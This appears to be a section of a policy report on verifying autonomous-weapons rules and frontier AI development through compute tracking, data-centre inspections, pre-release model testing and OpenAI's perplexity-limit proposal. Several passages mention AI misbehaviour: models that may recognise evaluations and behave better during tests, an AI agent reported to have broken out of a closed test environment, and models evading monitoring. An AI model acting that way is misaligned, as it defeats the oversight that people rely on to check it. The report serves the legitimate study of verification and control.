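Investigators can examine a captured weapon without its owner's consent. If its memory is intact and unencrypted, engineers can run its software and see how it responds to pictures of vehicles or people. The expert group defines autonomous weapons by what they are able to do, so such a test could settle whether Russia's V2U is one, regardless of how its pilots have used it so far.

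The examiner is usually the enemy, who has reason to exaggerate, so Ukraine's findings would carry more weight if a laboratory in a neutral country repeated the test. But neutral examiners can also lack decisive evidence. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in any particular attack.

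### Auditors, contracts and whistleblowers

Members of parliament and state auditors can examine secrets that a government would never show to a foreign inspector. An auditor could compare the number of weapons in service with the number of reviews, count the waivers, and check in a sample of cases how long officers spend on each target. The public would see only the conclusions.

The United States has part of such a system. Under a law passed in December 2024, the Pentagon must report to Congress's defence committees each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could show the committees whether Directive 3000.09 works as the Pentagon describes, although the public may never see them. They would not cover targeting-support software such as Maven. An audit also depends on whether the legislature wants to embarrass the government, and rival states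 have little reason to trust the findings. China and Russia have no independent parliament to conduct one.

Contracts provide information earlier than most other sources. According to a note by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, on a March 2026 event, armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will work together during procurement. A published requirement that software show how old its intelligence is, or let operators reject a target as easily as they approve it, would give outsiders something specific to check. A requirement to process 50 targets an hour would be just as informative. However, a contract describes what the ministry ordered, and later software updates or military orders can change how soldiers use the software.

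Whistleblowers can reveal what happens in practice. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. This duty would endanger soldiers unless they were protected from punishment. The Israeli officers who described Lavender spoke anonymously to journalists, so outsiders could neither question them nor compare their accounts with the army's files. An auditor with access to the officers and the files could have confirmed or refuted the accounts while keeping the officers' names secret.

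### Secure chips inside weapons

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an additional "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could certify what the main chip had done or prevent it from breaking certain rules. The paper focuses mainly on chips that train and run the most powerful models. In principle, a similar processor inside a weapon could certify which software was running, or block a launch until it received an operator's signed order.

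Each country would suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the device's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device could lock if the two processors disagreed. This idea is speculative and poorly suited to weapons. A lock might be tolerable in a data centre, but few commanders would send troops into battle with missiles that a rival's component could disable. Aarne and Petrie also warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws to restrict the other's chips.

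Their checks on production also work best for large numbers of compromised chips. If inspectors take apart one chip in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. For 20 compromised chips, enough for a small drone unit, the chance is only 2 per cent. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably escape their system, and a drone needs only a small amount.

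### The military objection about secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to resist these checks. Video from a drone shows the quality and range of its camera. An enemy can learn from test results which disguises the software fails to see through. A monitoring device might contain a flaw that lets someone track or disable the weapon, and an inspector may be a spy.

Much of this objection does not apply to the attack record, because the army keeps the video and the treaty organisation receives only hashes. Gubrud proposes opening the records only in an orderly inquiry into a suspicious event, and possibly for a small quota of random inspections. An inquiry might need only a few seconds of video. The recorder would have to hash each part of the record separately for the army to release just those seconds, because a single hash can confirm only the whole record.

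A leaked database of hashes could reveal useful intelligence, although Gubrud and Altmann write that it would not. The organisation would also hold the time of every attack, and an enemy with a complete list of these times could work out how fast a unit fights and when it rests. Inspectors could reduce the danger by collecting the data months later or by sealing the times as well.

Secrecy is a weaker argument against publishing annual totals of reviews, rejections and waivers, or against checks by a state's own auditors, who already handle secrets. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted at the expert group's closing session that nothing in the text requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Neither annual totals nor domestic audits would require a state to give source code to a rival, so a government that rejects both needs a better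 reason than protecting its technology.

### What the expert group's text offers

The chair's account of the September 2026 elements mentions no inspections, but negotiators in 2027 and 2028 could use several provisions in the text and its drafts as a basis for checks.

The most useful provision is a list of limits in the December 2025 draft, which called on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Commanders set these limits in advance, and a machine can record them. If an officer authorised at most four attacks on tanks within one hour, an investigator could compare the order with the weapon's log. Compliance with such limits is much easier to check than whether someone used "appropriate" judgement. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the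 detailed measures on human control in the July draft.

That draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is the natural basis for attack records, since a state has to store data before anyone can trace a decision. Some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair saying on 3 September that the terms mattered to many delegations and that the new draft explained them further. The chair also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that they can understand it.

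The wording on legal reviews became firmer. In January 2026, some participants complained that the draft treated reviews, testing and training as recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By the last day, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those using "must". But as Türkiye reads the word, the change creates no new duty for states not party to Additional Protocol I.

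Other changes removed possible starting points for checks. The December draft said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. On 3 September the chair shortened a paragraph, probably this one, to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The chair also deleted a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, a deletion that Austria and Brazil regretted. Without a rule on production or stocks, there would be no limit against which to check states' declarations of either.

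The ICRC wanted two further rules that would also have helped investigators. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and software trained to recognise people would be strong evidence of a violation. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Such objects remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon.

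### Mechanisms and cases

The table gives estimates of what each mechanism would have added in cases where a gap is documented, reported or suspected. The last column is a judgement based on each state's positions and conduct so far.

| Mechanism | Case | Would it have revealed the mismatch? | How soon? | Would the state have agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by function | Britain's 2017 definition | Yes, because Brimstone could choose vehicles | At the first annual report | Probably |
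| Declaration by function | China's proposed ban | Yes, if China listed its weapons honestly | At the first annual report | Doctrine perhaps, weapons unlikely |
| Summaries of legal reviews | American reviews under Directive 3000.09 | It would show whether reviews take place, but not how good they are | Within a year | Annual totals perhaps, summaries unlikely |
| Test observation | South Korea's gun turret | It would show that the lock works, but not that the turret has no other mode | Before purchase | Possibly |
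| Incident hotline | The school at Minab | No, though it could have brought an earlier admission | Hours | No, the two states were at war |
| Attack record at the console | The school at Minab | Partly: the order and what the officer saw, but not how the school became a target | Weeks after a request | No |
| Record of target approvals | Lavender | Yes, including the time spent on each name | Days after access | No |
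| Independent strike investigation | The school at Minab | Yes, with access to American files | Months | No |
| Examination of captured weapons | Russia's V2U | It could show whether the drone can choose targets, though Russia has not promised to avoid such weapons | Weeks to months after capture | Consent unnecessary |
| Parliamentary audit | Maven in Iran | Yes, if auditors saw rejection rates and review times | Months | Partly, if Congress insisted |
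| Procurement disclosure | Britain's Asgard | No gap shown; it could reveal the planned number of targets per officer | Before fielding | Partly |
| Protected whistleblowing | Lavender | Yes, if an auditor could check the accounts | Weeks, compared with about six months through the press | Unlikely |
| Secure chips | A Chinese swarm that nobody can recall | In theory, if every drone had one | Before launch | No |

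## Checking the development of frontier AI

Outsiders can check the development of frontier AI models more easily than they can check small AI-enabled weapons, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, while a drone can recognise a lorry with one cheap processor. Most proposals focus on compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and involve checking who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

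*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for focusing on compute. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny advanced chips to a buyer, as the United States does with export controls on China. Engineers can also count arithmetic operations, which give a rough measure of a model's capability. By contrast, data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses, as Baker and colleagues point out.

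Very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print the finest circuits.

The EU, Britain and the United States have nevertheless relied on companies' own reports of the compute they use, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check those reports. A fixed compute limit also goes out of date quickly, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years.

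### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues assume that companies and governments would first declare their large computing clusters and how they use them. A verifier would then have to answer four questions:

- Did the clusters really do what their owners declared?
- Did those activities comply with the rules?
- Do the declarations account for all of the clusters' time?
- Are there any hidden clusters?

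Violators choose the route where they are least likely to be caught, so a verification regime is only as strong as its least reliable answer to the four questions. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four.

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Basic versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them | Users must trust the chip's suppliers |
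| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
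| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start soon | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | In use for other weapons | Third parties can rarely check the findings |

The layers back each other up because they fail for different reasons. If a manufacturer hid a flaw in a chip, the chip's record might be false, but a sensor from another supplier could still show unexplained activity. If the sensor failed too, an engineer might report the secret project.

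However, the six layers give less protection than six independent checks would, because some share weaknesses. A project known to only a few loyal people could escape both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and the taps and sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their data. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially.

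### Counting and tracking chips

The checks would begin at the factory, where inspectors would record every advanced AI chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today because there are so few plants and nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. They leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which are probably larger than the technical ones.

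Once a chip is in a data centre, the verifier has to know that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check this. The simpler is for inspectors to visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, which requires access but no new technology. The more advanced is for the verifier to estimate the chip's location from its replies to messages from servers in known places.

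The second method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Singapore could not respond quickly enough to pass for one in California. The chip signs its response with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key. Existing chips probably need better protection before rival governments could rely on this method.

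Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. A chip register would still work if a developer divided its chips among ten buildings.

### Finding undeclared sites

A register of new chips does not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

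Knowing who owns the chips does not always reveal which buildings they are in. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15 per cent of the chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but even 1 per cent of them would be about 45,000 chips, enough for several large clusters.

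Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a standard unit. Baker and colleagues want rules to cover clusters as small as "thousands" of chips, so some of the clusters covered would be too small for satellites to find reliably. For those, verifiers would depend more on sales records, informants and staff.

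Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. Training could then take place at smaller sites, which resemble ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. The eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. If states registered all new chips, they would need to search thoroughly only once, for the chips made before registration began. Delay makes that search harder because more unregistered chips accumulate.

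### Inspecting a declared data centre

At a declared site, inspectors can compare the chips with the register, check the cameras and confirm that chips listed as switched off draw no power, but they cannot learn from these checks what the running chips are doing.

One way to avoid looking inside the computers is to limit how fast they can exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions in text needs far less. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but a very slow one to the outside, so it can serve customers but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

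If a site is allowed to train models, the verifier has to account for its computing time. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold California uses, would take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The cluster provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so one such run would use about 8 per cent of them. To rule out a secret run of that size, the verifier must account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours.

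Verifiers could do this in several ways:

- **Repeating some of the work.** The developer saves intermediate results during training. The verifier chooses some stages at random, repeats them on a separate computer and compares the results. The method needs a cluster that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, and rival states have not built one.
- **Classifying the work from outside.** Software can distinguish AI training from other tasks by a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten types of model when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who tries to mislead it.
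- **Measuring power.** Facilities already meter their electricity, which shows whether a large cluster is busy. It does not distinguish training a language model from simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published figures for false alarms.
- **Metering inside the chip.** In one design, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would count down a permitted amount of computation and then stop the chip. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

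Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, for example, but on-chip metering lacks working prototypes. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to withstand a hostile owner.

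Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If the firms started now, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Such a scheme is practical because chipmaking is concentrated, and that may change before then.

Ansari argues that these devices should reliably show whether someone has tampered with them, which is also the purpose of nuclear inspectors' seals. This standard is lower and more realistic than requiring the devices to be impossible to break, but it requires inspectors to return and examine them.

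### Interviewing and protecting staff

Staff can reveal things that meters can't record, such as an order to hide a test result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could realistically interview many of them.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether researchers obey a ban on certain kinds of AI research, many of them based on existing practice:

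- The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Chemical weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.
- The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

An AI inspectorate could copy all three. Scher also proposes that several employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no prohibited research. Anyone hiding a project would then have to let more people in on it or deceive them.

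These methods need little new technology, but they do need legal protection, which is hardest to provide in authoritarian states, where it matters most. A whistleblower there risks prison, and relatives may too, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also misuse interviews to intimidate scientists or steal trade secrets. Scher proposes that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview, but its officials could then silence a witness who wanted to report the government. Lie detectors are no solution, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

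### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips works much less well for monitoring research than for monitoring large training runs. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these improvements with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. That is one hundred-thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the training example. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every computer of this size.

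Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on many more chips, and these larger tests are easier to detect. A ban would also deter investors and most law-abiding scientists. Scher guesses that it would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level but calls this figure speculative.

AI systems may soon do much of the research. Anyone can copy them, and they are harder to find than human experts, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The paper does not settle which research a ban should cover, and no summit pledge comes close to such a ban. The difficulty of monitoring research still matters for compute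 limits, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

### What would have tested the summit promises

The governments at Bletchley and Seoul made promises about testing models and agreeing on which risks would be too severe. None promised to limit how much compute they use, so even a perfect register of the world's chips would have revealed little about whether they kept their promises.

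| Promise | What chip and workload checks could show | What access to the model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new model before release | That a large training run took place, and roughly when it ended | Which tests the institute ran, when, and with what results |
| Respect a threshold for severe risk | How much compute the developer used, a poor substitute for the risk | Whether the model has the dangerous ability, if the threshold is clear and the tests are good |
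| Hold back a model with intolerable risks | Whether a company is running an unreleased model on a large scale | Whether the results required it to hold the model back |

Testing access needs its own safeguards, because a company could show officials one model and release another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure part of a computer where neither side can see the other's secrets. In outline, this could work as follows:

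1. The developer sends the institute a hash of the model, which serves as its digital fingerprint.
2. The institute's tests and the developer's model enter the secure environment in encrypted form.
3. The environment releases only the results, together with the fingerprint of the model it tested.
4. After release, the developer's servers regularly report the fingerprint of the model they are running, and the institute compares the two.

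Baker and colleagues report that the British institute has piloted confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They expect current hardware to be vulnerable to attack, so it is better suited to a cooperative company than to a hostile state. The fingerprint would also have to cover filters and other safeguards around the model, since removing them can make the same model more dangerous.

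A government could demand such tests today under its own law, without waiting for new chips or an agreement with its rivals. Britain's institute has depended on companies' consent since 2023, and most of the companies that had agreed to give it early access were slow to do so. A legal right to test would have done more for the Bletchley and Seoul promises than any register of chips. If institutes also published the date of each test and a summary of the results, other governments could check whether testing came before release.

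Tests have limits too. An institute can examine only the models it knows about, so it would still need workload checks to find a secret one. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

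Governments also cannot use a test to enforce a threshold they have never agreed on. Even if they could measure perfectly how much a model helps someone make a nerve agent, they would still have to decide how much help is too much.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI suggested a measure that could be used to set such a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

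A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, the average loss is:

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the model's loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

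The measure is precise, and an institute could calculate it on text that the developer has never seen. But scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would stop Anthropic earlier. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the choice of test passage and training data would still affect the scores.

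On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which feedback teaches the model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

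Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be subject to the same limit, but OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones. If leading companies'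 models behaved the same way, which is uncertain, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress.

Halving the pace could still be worthwhile. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They accept that companies could game the limit, but they think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants those other measurements to include a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree less about the principle than about how much to rely on perplexity.

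The proposal is incomplete as a pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman and Brockman also report that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. Electricity records might show that its clusters were idle, but if the chips kept serving customers, a verifier would need workload records to confirm that training had stopped.

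### Which states could accept which tools

Governments will most easily accept checks they control themselves. The EU's AI Office already has powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and Britain has proposed a power to inspect and test. China requires many models to pass security assessments before companies offer them to the public. All three could add tests for severe risks and publish the date of each test. The United States tests leading models before release but keeps its framework secret, so publication would be a larger concession there than testing.

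As a further step, the international network of testing institutes could arrange for allies to share results. The United States would probably agree to common testing methods more readily than to a body with authority over its companies, since its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. China is not a founding member of the network, but it could still exchange methods with the members or have its own laboratories repeat published tests.

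States would find inspections of data centres much harder to accept. American companies would fear the theft of their models, and China would expose sites that its armed forces might also use. The American and Chinese governments might still allow inspectors into a few civilian centres if the inspectors only counted chips and checked their connections, but neither is likely to open a military cluster. States with few advanced chips have less to reveal and could agree sooner, especially if inspection helped them buy more. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some broad bans, which would also increase American companies' sales.

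China would have strong reasons to refuse monitoring features in chips designed in America. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc build the secure casing around the other's chips, giving each a reason to make its casing strong. They also suggest public designs that experts from every country can examine. Duplicate security components, one from each bloc, would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie hope that security will be cheap enough compared with the chip for the idea to survive a rise in the added cost from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent. The two blocs would still have to agree on a design.

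Any register of new chips also depends on governments outside the main rivalry. The Netherlands could help track ASML's machines, and South Korea the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make. Taiwan's cooperation is essential because of TSMC. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory, so a treaty would probably have to cover TSMC through a separate arrangement.

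States can gather intelligence on each other without consent, and they already watch each other's data centres. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have forbidden their parties to interfere with this kind of monitoring. A similar clause for AI would require less of the United States and China than inspections would, though satellites would still not show them what the chips in a data centre were running.
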